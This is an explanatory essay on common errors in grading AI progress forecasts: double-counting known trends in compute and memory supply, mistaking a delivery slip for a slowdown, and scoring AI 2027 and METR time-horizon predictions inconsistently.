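Many mistakes in these forecasts come from counting the same information twice. HBM has been sold out since 2023, so the recent capability trend already reflects a memory shortage. Another sell-out is a reason to lower the forecast only if it implies that labs' compute will grow more slowly than it did during the period used to fit the trend. Likewise, news that compute sales have grown 2.5-fold is no reason to raise a forecast, because they have grown at that rate since 2024.

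Forecasters can also confuse a slip, which moves deliveries to a later quarter, with a slowdown, which leaves labs further behind every year. Someone who mistook the Rubin slip for a slowdown would keep lowering their forecast long after the chips had arrived.

Accurate hardware predictions can make a forecast of AI progress look better than it was, so the score can depend on how graders weight the predictions afterwards. In AI 2027, seven of the 15 measurable predictions for 2025 were about compute. The AI Futures Project put progress at 75% of the predicted pace when it weighted all 15 equally, but at about 65% in its main estimate, which gives compute less weight.

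By August 2026 the forecasters put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, so the rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up. A fair comparison would use the same questions both times.

Even the original forecast can be unclear. The graph of time horizons published with AI 2027 contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time, had advanced at 66% of the pace on that graph but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying forecasting model. The prediction was therefore a clear miss or almost exactly right, depending on which version is scored. Saving the forecast's numbers, along with the code or spreadsheet that produced them, avoids this problem.
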